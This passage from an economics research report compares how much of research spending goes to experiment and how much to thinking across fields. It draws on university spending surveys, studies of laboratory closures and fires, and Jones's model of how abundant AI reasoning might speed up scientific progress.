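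All four of their figures are 1.9 to 2.0 times the recalculated ones, which suggests a consistent difference in method rather than mistakes in particular fields. They may have added federal and nonfederal purchases to a total that already includes both, which would double every share, but this is only a guess. Until someone explains the gap, the recalculated figures are safer to use because anyone can check them against the published tables.

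Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that science has "enormous room for more capital-intensive approaches" and used the shares in a model of economic growth. Halving the field figures would seem to strengthen that conclusion, although equipment bought for individual projects is only part of the capital that scientists use.

### What the equipment figure leaves out

The invented mouse project from the beginning of this report spent 32 percent of its budget on reagents, mice and fees for a shared microscope. HERD would record an equipment share of zero, because the team bought no equipment. All three expenses would count as "other direct costs", a category that also includes plane tickets to conferences.

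Those missing purchases could easily change the order of the fields. In 2024, chemistry's equipment share was 5.2 percentage points higher than biology's. NCSES does not publish other direct costs by field, but across all fields they averaged 22 percent of spending. If biologists spent 20 percent of their money on supplies, animals and laboratory services, and chemists spent 12 percent, biology would have the higher share of experimental purchases, including equipment, at 23 percent to chemistry's 20. These percentages are hypothetical, but biologists do have to keep buying cells, antibodies and animals, while a chemist's spectrometer can last for years.

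Individual purchase records could show whether this happens. Many US universities contribute theirs to UMETRICS, a research data set that links grant payments to the staff and suppliers who received them. Sorting those payments by field would distinguish spending on antibodies from spending on airfares, which the survey cannot do.

What counts as equipment also depends on the university, because each one sets its own price threshold for capitalizing a purchase. For software, the most common threshold in 2024 was $5,000, but more than 100 universities used $100,000, according to NCSES. If equipment thresholds differ too, two universities could buy the same pump and only one would count it as equipment.

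Buildings are also missing, because universities report construction and renovation in a separate NCSES survey of research facilities. HERD includes some of the cost indirectly, since overhead covers depreciation. But ICF reports that universities calculate overhead using a rate negotiated with the government that may be three or more years old, so the amount isn't directly tied to that year's depreciation. Overhead also isn't divided by field. A chemistry building with fume hoods and an economics building with offices therefore don't affect either field's equipment share.

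Some equipment that should count may also be missing. In 2019 NCSES invited representatives of ten universities to a workshop on how they reported capital spending. They were confident about purchases from outside grants, because their accounting systems label those accounts as research. Several thought they were underreporting equipment bought with their university's own money, since it often came from accounts with more than one purpose. Some also excluded grants that paid only for equipment, after the survey's reviewers had told them that such grants did not fund research "activity". A grant for the same instrument could count in full if it included even a small amount of research.

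These omissions probably affect laboratory fields most. A new chemistry professor may spend much of a start-up package on instruments, while a new economist has little to buy except computers and data. HERD is supposed to include start-up packages but does not report them separately by field. If the university paid for the chemist's instruments from an account it had not labeled as research, HERD would not include them.

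Pay may be the largest experimental cost. HERD counts technicians separately from researchers and support staff, but it does not break down pay by these groups, and the published headcounts are not by field. The 44 percent that goes to salaries and benefits therefore combines the pay of a nurse who draws blood in a clinical trial with that of a statistician who analyzes the results. This helps explain why the health sciences rank so low, since a trial needs a lot of staff time and many patients but may need no new equipment.

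### Telescopes and accelerators on someone else's budget

In astronomy and particle physics, the most important equipment often belongs to an organization other than the university. A group that uses a national observatory may receive its telescope nights free, so the cost never appears in the university's accounts.

Suppose an astronomy group spends $600,000 a year, with 4.4 percent going to equipment, the average for its field. It also gets four nights a year on a telescope that costs $24 million a year to run and is used on 300 nights. Each night costs $80,000, so the group's four nights cost $320,000. Adding this amount to both the group's equipment spending and its total spending raises equipment's share from 4.4 to 38 percent.

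If the telescope cost $450 million to build and lasts 30 years, construction adds $50,000 to the cost of each night, excluding interest. Including this cost, equipment and telescope time make up 49 percent of the cost of the group's research. The astronomers' work is the same, and HERD would still record 4 percent.

These numbers are invented, but the real spending outside the survey is large. HERD excludes federally funded research and development centers, such as Los Alamos and the Fermilab accelerator laboratory near Chicago. The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research in 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. By comparison, universities spent $4.2 billion on physics and astronomy combined in 2024.

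Most of the centers' money has nothing to do with university physicists, and much of it pays for weapons research. But including even a small part of the centers' spending would greatly raise the equipment share of physics and astronomy. The next table shows the effect if a certain percentage of that spending goes to running facilities for university physicists and astronomers, and all of that money is counted as equipment.

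| Part of the centers' spending included | Amount | Share for equipment and facilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 7% |
| 2% | $0.6 billion | 19% |
| 5% | $1.6 billion | 32% |
| 10% | $3.2 billion | 47% |

The true percentage is unknown and would have to come from the accounts of individual facilities. The calculation also leaves out foreign facilities such as CERN and construction that other budgets pay for. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists the construction of major research facilities in a separate account from research grants.

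Counting all facility costs as experiment makes the shares in the table somewhat too high, because accelerator staff also analyze data, write papers and attend meetings. Some of these facilities also serve chemists and biologists, who use intense X-rays from accelerators to study materials and proteins. The spending figures for those fields also leave out some facility costs, though probably a smaller amount relative to their budgets.

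The cost of a telescope is easier to divide among research groups than the cost of a collider. An observatory can assign each night to one group, but hundreds of groups may analyze the same collisions, and all of them need the machine. Dividing the collider's cost equally among them gives a reasonable average for the field. However, a new group of theorists who download the data doesn't add to the total, because the collider costs the same with or without them.

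The reverse also happens, as with the microscope in the mouse project. An astronomy department that buys a telescope from its research accounts can have a far higher equipment share that year than one that does the same observing on a telescope it books by the night.

### How secure is the ordering?

Chemistry and physics spend the largest shares of their research money on equipment, followed by engineering, astronomy, computer science, biology, mathematics, the health sciences and economics. This order is fairly reliable as a ranking of fields by their purchases of expensive instruments. The share in physics is more than ten times the share in economics, and the gap appears in both 2020 and 2024. The order within the top three is not reliable, nor is the order of mathematics and the health sciences.

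NCSES identifies another source of error. Its field categories don't always match a university's departments, so the university has to adjust how it assigns spending to fields. For example, a biochemist's mass spectrometer could count toward biology or chemistry. Moving $50 million of equipment, and nothing else, from chemistry to biology would lower chemistry's equipment share from 8.3 to 6.3 percent and barely change biology's.

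The list needs several corrections to rank fields by how much of their research is experiment. Physics and astronomy should have higher shares than they do in HERD, because other budgets cover their largest instruments. Biology and the health sciences should also have higher shares, because they spend heavily on supplies, animals, and staff who work with patients. Computer science should move down if computation doesn't count as experiment. Mathematics stays near the bottom after these corrections.

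Economics probably does too, but this is less certain. Almost all the cost of interviewing 2,000 farmers, for instance, would be pay, travel and purchased services. An economics department could spend half its money on such surveys and still have an equipment share of zero.

Bertolotti and colleagues estimated funding weights that were highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences, which supports part of this order. The weights cover all research funding, so the agreement does not depend on the narrow definition of equipment. Like HERD, however, they can miss the cost of facilities that researchers use for free. A physicist who gets free beam time has no reason to include the accelerator when judging how much more research funding would help.

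## What happened to research when laboratories closed or were destroyed

Accounts and time diaries show how researchers divide their money and hours, but not how much they would still discover if their experiments stopped. If two laboratories that spend the same share of their time on experiments had to stop them, one might carry on with public data, while the other would have nothing to publish after writing up its last results. Fires, bombs and the COVID-19 pandemic have interrupted experiments, often while leaving the scientists free to think.

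These interruptions also bear on what cheaper thinking would do, because halving the number of experiments and doubling the amount of thinking both double the thinking behind each experiment. Suppose that doubling both inputs would double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Then

output with twice the thinking = 2 × output with half the experiments

If losing half its experiments cuts a laboratory's output by 20 percent, doubling its thinking instead would raise output by 60 percent, because 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the loss cuts output by 45 percent, doubling the thinking would add only 10 percent. Using this formula requires an episode that removed a known fraction of experiments, changed nothing else and lasted long enough for output to respond. None of the episodes described here meets all three requirements.

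### Closed laboratories in spring 2020

By mid-April 2020, most research institutions in the United States and Europe had suspended nonessential work on site. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 4,535 professors and other lead researchers about their weekly working hours before the pandemic and at the time of the survey. Ninety-one percent said their institution was closed to nonessential staff.

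| Activity | Hours per week before | Hours per week in April 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 23.6 | 17.9 | −24% |
| Teaching | 16.4 | 16.1 | −2% |
| Fundraising | 8.6 | 7.8 | −9% |
| Other duties | 12.8 | 12.7 | −1% |
| Total | 61.4 | 54.4 | −11% |

Research accounted for 5.8 of the 7 hours lost. Scientists in biochemistry, biology, chemistry and chemical engineering lost the most research time, 30 to 40 percent on average. Those in mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics lost the least. The largest fall was about four times the smallest, so the smallest was around 10 percent.

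Mathematicians also had children at home, courses to move online and a pandemic to worry about. Their loss is therefore a crude estimate of how much scientists who didn't need a laboratory lost during the pandemic. Subtracting it from the loss among laboratory scientists leaves 20 to 30 percentage points that closed laboratories might explain.

That is far more than the time lab heads spend at the bench. In the hypothetical seven-person laboratory, a closure that stopped only bench work would remove 5 percent of the head's research hours and 48 percent of the whole laboratory's. Real lab heads may also have lost some of the planning, supervision and analysis that go with running experiments. Students and postdocs may have lost even more time, but the analysis did not include them.

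Myers and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of laboratory work from that of home life, comparing scientists with similar careers, funding and families. Scientists with a child aged five or under lost about 16 percentage points more research time than otherwise similar colleagues, an effect about as large as that of working in a laboratory field. But only 19 percent of respondents had a child that young, so having young children accounts for about 3 points of the average fall. Teaching hours hardly changed, although the move to online courses may have taken extra time before the survey began.

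Most of the differences between fields shrank in this comparison, but the gap between bench sciences and theoretical or computational fields remained statistically significant. The regression may have shrunk the differences too much, because it adjusts for each scientist's funding, and running a laboratory is one of the main reasons scientists need a lot of funding.

About 65 percent of respondents worked at a closed institution without an exemption. Losing access to the workplace did not help predict how much research time a scientist lost. However, the regression estimated a single effect of closure for all fields, so economists who could work at home would have diluted any effect on chemists. Comparing chemists who had exemptions with chemists who did not would be a better test.

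Lost research time also varied much more among scientists in the same field than between fields. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points for the field averages and 50.5 points for individuals around their field's average, so field explains only about 2 percent of the variation.

The response rate was about 1.6 percent, partly because spam filters caught many of the invitations. Compared with a national survey of American scientists with doctorates, the respondents included higher shares of women, parents and people without tenure. Scientists with children at home may have been especially keen to report their difficulties, which would exaggerate the average loss.

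Korbel and Stegle's survey, *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life scientists*, distinguished "wet lab" researchers, who handle materials such as cells and chemicals, from "dry lab" researchers, who work on computers. Overall, 57 percent of respondents had lost some of their work, and 25 percent had lost between one and six months of it. The paper also gives figures of 73 percent for wet labs and 31 percent for dry labs, which presumably refer to losing any work at all, since both are above 25 percent.

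Only 10 percent of the wet-lab scientists felt at least 80 percent as productive as usual, compared with 29 percent of the dry-lab scientists. The gap is consistent with a loss from closed laboratories, but the comparison doesn't adjust for childcare or teaching. The other 71 percent of dry-lab scientists felt less than 80 percent as productive as usual, even though they hadn't lost access to a bench. However, *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on computational biology early career researchers*, a retrospective study, concludes that people in that field could maintain their productivity at home. The early disruption to dry-lab scientists had little to do with experiments and may have faded as they got used to working at home.

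### Why publications fell less than research time

A follow-up survey in *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) found that the loss of working time had shrunk from 7.1 hours a week to 2.2 by January 2021. Scientists also reported only moderately fewer publications and submissions in 2020 than in 2019. But they had started fewer new projects, and that drop would not show up in publication counts until years later. The biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues asked about took six years on average, so most papers published in 2020 must have relied on experiments from before the pandemic.

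The recovery in hours cannot be credited to reopened laboratories alone, because childcare and teaching arrangements had changed since April as well.

Scientists who couldn't do experiments had plenty of other work. *Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on Physician-Scientist Trainees to Faculty* surveyed 319 graduate students, 83 percent of whom worked in a wet lab. During the pandemic, 89 percent spent time on data analysis and experimental design, 85 percent on reading and 59 percent on drafting papers.

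Unused data can hide a laboratory's dependence on experiments during a closure. For example, a laboratory might spend half its time collecting data and half writing it up. Each month it collects enough data for one paper and writes one paper, and it has unused data for six more. If experiments stop for three months, everyone writes full time, and the laboratory finishes six papers instead of three. When experiments resume, it goes back to one paper a month and ends the year with 15 papers instead of 12. Its dependence on experiments shows up only in its stock of unused data, which has fallen from six papers' worth to none. If experiments had stopped all year, it would have published six papers and then no more.

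Publication counts from a short closure can therefore be misleading even about the direction of the effect. Real laboratories are less flexible, because a technician can't always write papers, but many have unanalyzed data.

Scientists' forecasts fit this pattern. Myers and colleagues told each respondent to assume that the pandemic would last a randomly chosen one to eight more months, then asked them to predict their publications for 2020 and 2021. Each additional month lowered the expected number of papers by 0.63 percent. Losing 24 percent of research time in one of those 24 months means losing 1 percent of the two-year total, so the scientists expected to lose about 0.6 percent of their papers for every 1 percent of research time lost. Some of the missing papers would have appeared after 2021, and the question concerned the length of the pandemic, not how long laboratories would stay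 closed.

### Fires, floods and sabotage

The destruction of a laboratory can affect research for much longer. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) identified 102 fires, natural disasters, technical failures, attacks and other incidents that destroyed research equipment or materials between 1980 and 2012. They excluded incidents that killed or injured scientists or were linked to apparent carelessness.

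The economists followed 244 heads of damaged laboratories for up to 20 years. They matched each one with an unaffected scientist at another institution who worked in the same research area and had a similar publication record, career length and institutional rank. The two groups had published at about the same rate before the disasters. Afterward, the affected lab heads published 16 percent fewer papers than their matches, or about 0.6 fewer a year, and the gap had not closed 15 years later.

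The next table weights papers by the standing of the journal and converts the regression coefficients into percentages.

| Group | Change in weighted publications | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All affected lab heads | −18% | Yes |
| Same department, no damage | +8% | No |
| Damage below $100,000 | −8% | No |
| $100,000 to $1 million | −20% | Yes |
| $1 million to $10 million | −26% | Yes |
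| $10 million or more | −21% | Only weakly |
| Lost only generic equipment | −6% | No |
| Lost specialized equipment or materials | −24% | Yes |

Undamaged neighboring labs did not decline, which suggests that the loss of equipment mattered rather than the general upheaval in the department. Affected lab heads were more likely to stop publishing or move to a lower-ranked institution, but the long-term effect remained after excluding those who did. Citations to the affected lab heads' earlier papers did not fall, so a damaged reputation is an unlikely explanation.

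Baruffaldi and Gaessler also compared papers by the lab head's position in the list of authors. The number of papers with the lab head last, the usual position for whoever provides the laboratory, fell by 18 percent, while the number with the lab head first did not fall. This makes stress or lost motivation a less plausible explanation for the decline, because the lab head does most of the work on first-author papers. However, the number of papers with the lab head in the middle fell by 20 percent, so the decline wasn't confined to work done mainly in the lab head's own laboratory.

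"Generic" equipment is anything a laboratory can buy. "Specialized" equipment and materials are those that scientists make or collect for their own research, such as custom instruments, specimens and genetically engineered animals. The University of California, Santa Cruz, estimated that a 2002 fire there cost $4 million, but one scientist thought the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

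Such strains are the product of years of labor and past experiments, which HERD would record mainly as salaries and supplies. The effects of destruction can therefore overstate how much scientists need new experiments, because a fire can burn the results of old experiments along with the means of doing new ones. Among lab heads who lost specialized equipment or materials, those who also lost data or research notes published 32 percent less. Those who kept their data published 16 percent less, a decline not clearly different from zero. Part of the damage therefore came from losing information the scientists already had.

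Replacing lost equipment has the opposite effect. Insurers, universities and relief funds often paid for new equipment, so most laboratories could start experimenting again. Lab heads who lost only off-the-shelf equipment, and whose laboratories were among the oldest third, later published 63 percent more than the lab heads they were matched with (margin of error about 25 to 113 percent). They seem to have benefited from having to upgrade. An average that includes them understates the effect of losing equipment permanently.

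Some scientists also recovered by changing topics. Among those who lost specialized equipment or materials, output fell by 33 percent in newer laboratories but by only 16 percent in older ones. The heads of the older laboratories were also more likely to take up new topics. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that an established collection of instruments and samples can keep scientists working on a topic after better topics have appeared. They acknowledge that the heads of older laboratories may also differ in funding, seniority and contacts.

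Applying the constant-returns formula to the 16 percent drop in papers requires knowing how much experimental capacity the laboratories had after rebuilding. If they had half their former capacity, doubling the thinking in an undamaged laboratory would raise output by 68 percent. If they had 80 percent, a quarter more thinking in an undamaged laboratory would raise output by only 5 percent. More thinking would be quite valuable on its own in the first case, but experiments would be a severe bottleneck in the second.

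In *Fire and Mice* (2020), Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler studied a 1989 fire at the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest mouse breeder, that killed about 400,000 mice and caused a shortage across North America. The fire deprived scientists elsewhere of an experimental input but left their own laboratories intact. The economists identified which scientists used the affected strains and found that the shortage had the strongest effect on those with no substitute available. Affected scientists also published more on topics that were new to them. So even within biology, scientists' dependence on a particular experimental input varies with how easily they can replace it or change topics.

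### Bombed buildings and dismissed scientists

The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and within little more than a decade Allied bombing had also destroyed research facilities there. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the two kinds of loss, using differences in how much each department lost.

| Loss | Short-run fall in output | Did the fall last? |
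|---|---|---|
| 10% of human capital (scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of physical capital (facilities) | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing scientists had four times the effect of losing the same percentage of facilities. This does not show that thinking matters four times as much as experiment, because people and buildings each contribute to both. A dismissed chemist takes away bench skills as well as ideas, and bombing destroyed offices and lecture rooms along with laboratories. A scientist whose laboratory was in ruins could also sometimes borrow a colleague's.

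Departments recovered from bombing, while the individual lab heads in the later disasters did not recover on average. A possible explanation, offered by Baruffaldi and Gaessler, is that a department can rebuild with modern facilities and hire scientists who bring new lines of research, even if a scientist who lost a lifetime's collection never catches up. For forecasts of scientific progress as a whole, the recovery of departments may be the better guide, because another group can take over a question that one scientist has to abandon.

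War usually harms people and damages equipment at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects on research. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers after Russia's invasion. The war also damaged 22 percent of the country's top universities, and about 5 percent of its most prolific scientists began publishing with a foreign affiliation. The decline therefore can't be attributed specifically to lost laboratories.

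### A new X-ray source near Oxford

If a lack of experimental capacity holds research back, adding capacity should raise output. Britain added some in January 2007, when it opened the Diamond Light Source, a £380 million synchrotron in Oxfordshire. A synchrotron is a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays and other light. Academic users apply for time on the machine and pay nothing if they publish their results.

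The government first planned to build Diamond at Daresbury, near Manchester, and chose Oxfordshire only after a long political dispute. *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2013) used Daresbury as the comparison site. It tracked papers in related subjects by local area and found that output within 25 kilometers of Diamond rose by about six standard deviations. The increase included papers by scientists who did not use Diamond, and it did not extend beyond the immediate surroundings.

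In the published version, Helmers and Overman attribute the increase to more research inputs near the site, not to more productive scientists. *Where top science gets done*, a summary by What Works Growth, adds that the extra research came from new scientists, not from existing ones who relocated. Diamond therefore seems to have increased the amount of thinking in the area as well as experiment. The study cannot separate the two effects, and it gives no evidence that a fixed group of scientists would discover more with extra machine time.

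The study also measures where research happened, not how much Britain gained overall. Diamond reimburses British academics' travel costs and accepts samples by mail, so a chemist in Scotland could benefit without adding a paper to the Oxfordshire count. Daresbury's older synchrotron closed in August 2008, and any research lost there would have widened the gap between the two sites without adding to the national total.

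Some scientists told Helmers and Overman that without the Diamond synchrotron they would have used one abroad, so Diamond saved them travel and perhaps waiting time. Others said they could not have pursued their research at all, so for them access to Diamond was a true bottleneck. Counting papers written near the machine does not distinguish between these groups.

### How the order of fields compares with university budgets

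The pandemic survey and university accounts give similar results for some fields but not others. The table combines equipment shares calculated from the HERD survey for 2024 with the results of the April 2020 survey.

| Field | Equipment's share of research spending | Loss of research time in April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 8.3% | Among the largest |
| Computer science | 4.1% | Among the smallest |
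| Biology | 3.1% | Among the largest |
| Mathematics | 1.8% | Among the smallest |
| Economics | 0.5% | Among the smallest |

Chemistry is near the top by both measures, and mathematics and economics are near the bottom. Biology and computer science swap ranks between the two, which supports the corrections that the equipment figures seemed to need, moving biology up and computer science down. A field that lost little research time in the closures doesn't always do little experiment. Economists who had planned to interview farmers couldn't do so, but they could work on existing data instead.

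The closures do not establish how much medicine depends on experiment, and equipment shares do not either. After adjusting for scientists' characteristics, Myers and colleagues found signs that research time in the health sciences had risen, possibly because of work on COVID-19, although they could not rule out no change. Closures are a poor measure for physics and astronomy for a different reason. A physicist with years of stored collider data can keep working through a long shutdown, no matter how much the field depends on the collider.

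Lab heads who lost specialized equipment or materials in a disaster published 25 percent less in engineering and the natural sciences, and 24 percent less in a group that combined agriculture, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. But Baruffaldi and Gaessler studied only laboratories that had substantial equipment or materials to lose, and few of them were in the social sciences or humanities. Their result suggests that scientists who have built up a specialized laboratory depend on it to a similar degree in both groups. Fields may therefore differ mainly in how many of their scientists have such a laboratory.

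## How growth and takeoff models use these shares

Economists and forecasters of AI progress mostly want to know how much faster research would go if thinking became abundant. No past episode can answer that, since fires and closures only show what happens when research loses experiments. They therefore use models, most of which include a cost share. The result depends as much on where the share enters the model as on its size, so the same share of one-third can imply that AI would roughly double the rate of progress or raise it ninefold.

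### Jones's model of research tasks

One of the most explicit of these models is in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern economist Benjamin Jones. It treats research as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing up results. People can do all of the tasks and machines can do some of them. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and machine prices as given, and divides its money to make the fastest progress. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine does at least as much per dollar as a person would.

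Progress depends on a kind of average across the tasks:

rate of progress = constant × (average of output^θ)^(1/θ)

θ (theta) sets how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. If θ were 1, the formula would be an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task could make up for poor work on another. Jones assumes θ is below zero, which makes the tasks complements. A project then needs all of them, and those with the lowest output count the most.

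Jones sets θ to −1 in most of his examples, which gives the harmonic average. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) illustrates this with a cancer project in which every task starts with a productivity of 1. If half the tasks become infinitely productive and the other half stay at 1, the harmonic average rises only to 2. Economists often describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so it is 0.5 when θ is −1.

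### What better machines can do

If every machine becomes 1 percent more productive, progress speeds up by s percent, where s is the non-labor share of research spending. Jones sets s at about one-third, because American and OECD statistics put the labor share at around two-thirds. The company accounts described earlier give a value for s of 30 to 32 percent.

Larger improvements are worth less than this rule suggests. As machines get better, the laboratory needs to spend less on their tasks, and more of its budget goes to people, whose work has not improved. With s at one-third and θ at −1, doubling the productivity of machines raises the rate of progress by 23 percent. A tenfold improvement raises it by 68 percent, and a hundredfold improvement by 104 percent. However good the machines become, progress cannot rise above a ceiling:

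ceiling = (1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

When θ is −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2. The ceiling is therefore 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

All of Jones's main cases follow the same rule. When θ is −1, the ceiling is 1 divided by the square of the share of current spending that goes to tasks that do not improve.

| Tasks that become unlimited and free | Spending share of the other tasks | Ceiling on progress |
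|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The 1.44 multiple applies if AI can do only half of what laboratories now buy machines and materials for. The 225 requires perfect microscopes, mice and buildings as well as perfect AI, and Jones notes that multiples this large are further out of reach if experimental machines do not improve. Under the rule, if AI took over 90 percent of human tasks but could not improve half of what non-labor spending buys, the ceiling would be 18. If it could improve none of what that spending buys, the ceiling would be about 6. If it also took over only 43 percent of human tasks, the share of a medical scientist's tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought needed only reasoning, the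 ceiling would be 2.

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold, which is at the lower end of how much the Industrial Revolution sped up economic growth. With θ at −1, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the tasks that don't improve account for less than 32 percent of spending. Even with perfect machines, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks to reach it.

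Jones uses this result to address a question from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much and how soon being smarter helps with a task, and what other factors become limiting when intelligence is plentiful. He imagined a data center with millions of AI geniuses working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's model, each small percentage increase in machine intelligence speeds up progress by at most s times that percentage, and the return shrinks toward zero as the machines get smarter. If people still had to do more than half of their current research tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold.

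These multiples describe the immediate effect on one line of research. The lasting effect on a growth rate is probably smaller, because ideas seem to get harder to find as a field advances. The economy also depends on many fields, and the slow ones limit overall growth. Still, Jones argues that much smaller gains would matter. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, a factor of 1.44, would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years instead of about 15 times.

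### When only experiments still cost money

In the 2.25 case, machines become perfect and people stay the same. Cheap thinking is closer to the reverse. Let e be the cost share of experiment, including pay for bench time, and suppose everything else becomes free and unlimited. If θ is −1 and the laboratory divides its budget well, then

1 / progress = e / experiments + (1 − e) / everything else

where progress, experiments and everything else all start at 1. Once everything else is unlimited, the last term disappears, leaving

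progress = experiments / e

If the laboratory keeps its spending on experiments the same, progress rises to 1/e times its original rate. But since it no longer has to pay for anything else, it can put its whole budget into experiments. It can then buy 1/e times as many, and progress rises to 1/e² times its original rate. Jones's formula also gives 1/e² when s is replaced by 1 − e.

The next table applies this to the rough estimates made earlier from company accounts.

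| Cost share of experiment | Source of the estimate | Same spending on experiments (1/e) | Savings buy more experiments (1/e²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Drug companies, low | 7.7 times | 59 times |
| 30% | Drug companies, middle | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| One-third | Other chemical companies, middle | 3 times | 9 times |
| 61% | Drug companies, high | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

The three estimates for drug companies come from the same accounts, but the highest ceiling they give is 22 times the lowest. Even the smaller disagreement, between 13 percent and one-third, changes the speedup from 59-fold to ninefold.

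The formula is useless for fields with very little experiment. If experiment were 1 percent of the cost of pure mathematics, the ceiling would be 10,000, and if it were 2 percent, 2,500. Something else, such as the time people need to understand the results, would limit mathematics long before it reached either ceiling. Jones draws only the general conclusion that a superintelligent AI could speed up mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

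The one-third is also easy to misread. In Jones's example, it is the share of spending that improves, so the ceiling is 2.25. Misreading it as the share that does not improve would give a ceiling of 9.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

A θ of −1 already lets thinking replace many experiments. If e is one-third, a laboratory with unlimited thinking would still need a third of its present experiments to match its present rate of progress. If e is 13 percent, it would need 13 percent of them. For other values of θ, the two ceilings are e^(1/θ) and e^((1 − θ)/θ).

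The next table sets e at one-third. It also shows how much progress would fall if a laboratory lost half its experiments and nothing else changed.

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Loss from halving experiments | Ceiling, same spending on experiments | Ceiling, savings buy more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21% | None | None |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 23% | 9 times | 27 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 25% | 3 times | 9 times |
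| −2 | 0.33 | 29% | 1.7 times | 5.2 times |

Losing half the experiments reduces progress by 21 to 29 percent in every row, while the ceilings range from about 2 to infinity. A study of damaged laboratories would therefore have to be extremely precise to distinguish these values of θ, and none of the studies described earlier had data on the fraction of experiments lost. Ordinary changes in research budgets can't distinguish them either, because they are too small to show what unlimited thinking would do.

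Jones's main evidence for a θ of about −1 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But the study compared teams made up of different people, so it measured how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. It is a guess that thinking makes up for missing experiments to the same degree.

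He also argues from history that much better research tools have not made progress explode in economics, astronomy or biology. A computer can run a regression in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and telescopes and microscopes vastly outperform the eye. In his talk, he adds that computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as 50 years ago, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled.

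This rules out a θ near 1 but does little to distinguish −1 from, for instance, −0.25. Suppose calculation once took 5 percent of economists' research budgets. Making it free would have sped up economics by 11 percent if θ is −1 and by 29 percent if it is −0.25, but nobody measures progress in economics well enough to notice the difference.

The list of tasks can also change, because new tools can create new tasks for people. Jones reports that Hall (2025), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"*, observes that computing radically improved key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work. If thinking becomes easier, it could likewise lead to new experiments by producing more theories to test.

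It could also make some experiments unnecessary, to a degree that no single θ describes. But a drug company cannot skip a trial that the regulator requires, however sure its scientists are of the result. For required trials, θ is effectively minus infinity, and more thinking helps only by improving the choice of drugs to test.

Jones suggests that a better way to estimate θ for a particular kind of research is to give people or AI systems a research problem, vary how much of each task they can do, and measure the results. To compare thinking with experiment, one could vary how much time teams have to think and how many laboratory runs they get. Testing three amounts of each, in all nine combinations, would show whether extra thinking still helps when experiments are scarce.

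### Problems with using budget shares

Jones's human tasks include bench work, so AI cannot take over all of them by reasoning. In the invented mouse project, pay was 57 percent of the budget. If all pay is counted as pay for thinking, the other 43 percent of spending does not improve, and the ceiling is 5.4 when θ is −1. But a third of the pay was for hours spent on experiments. If AI makes only the other hours free, 62 percent of the spending remains, and the ceiling falls to 2.6. The 1/e² formula gives 4 because it also leaves out the cost of the building.

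A second difficulty is that a cost share is informative about progress only if laboratories pay for what they use. The invented astronomy group spent 4.4 percent of its own budget on equipment and got its telescope nights free. Using 4.4 percent as the cost share of experiment gives a ceiling of more than 500. Including the full cost of the telescope raises the share to 49 percent and lowers the ceiling to about 4.

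Prices would change too. Jones takes them as given because research is only about 3 percent of the economy, which is reasonable for electricity or office space but not for beam time or laboratory mice, nearly all of which go to research. With e at one-third, a laboratory that stops paying for everything else can triple its spending on experiments. If the price of an experiment doubles because every other laboratory is doing the same, the laboratory gets only 1.5 times as many experiments, and progress rises 4.5-fold instead of ninefold. If the supply of experiments cannot grow, progress rises threefold, and the extra money goes to the owners of the equipment.

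Other changes would make experiments easier to run. If scientists no longer had to write papers and analyze data, they could spend that time at the bench. The mouse project's team spent only 40 percent of its hours there. AI could also design cheaper instruments and laboratory robots, which would put experiments themselves among the tasks that AI improves.

### More research without faster answers

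Jones's rate of progress measures progress per dollar, not how long a particular answer takes. The durations in this table are invented, but they show how different the two can be for a new drug.

| Stage | Years now | Years if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, analysis and writing before trials | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal experiments | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 1 trial | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 2 trial | 2 | 2 |
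| Phase 3 trial | 3 | 3 |
| Planning and analysis between trials | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

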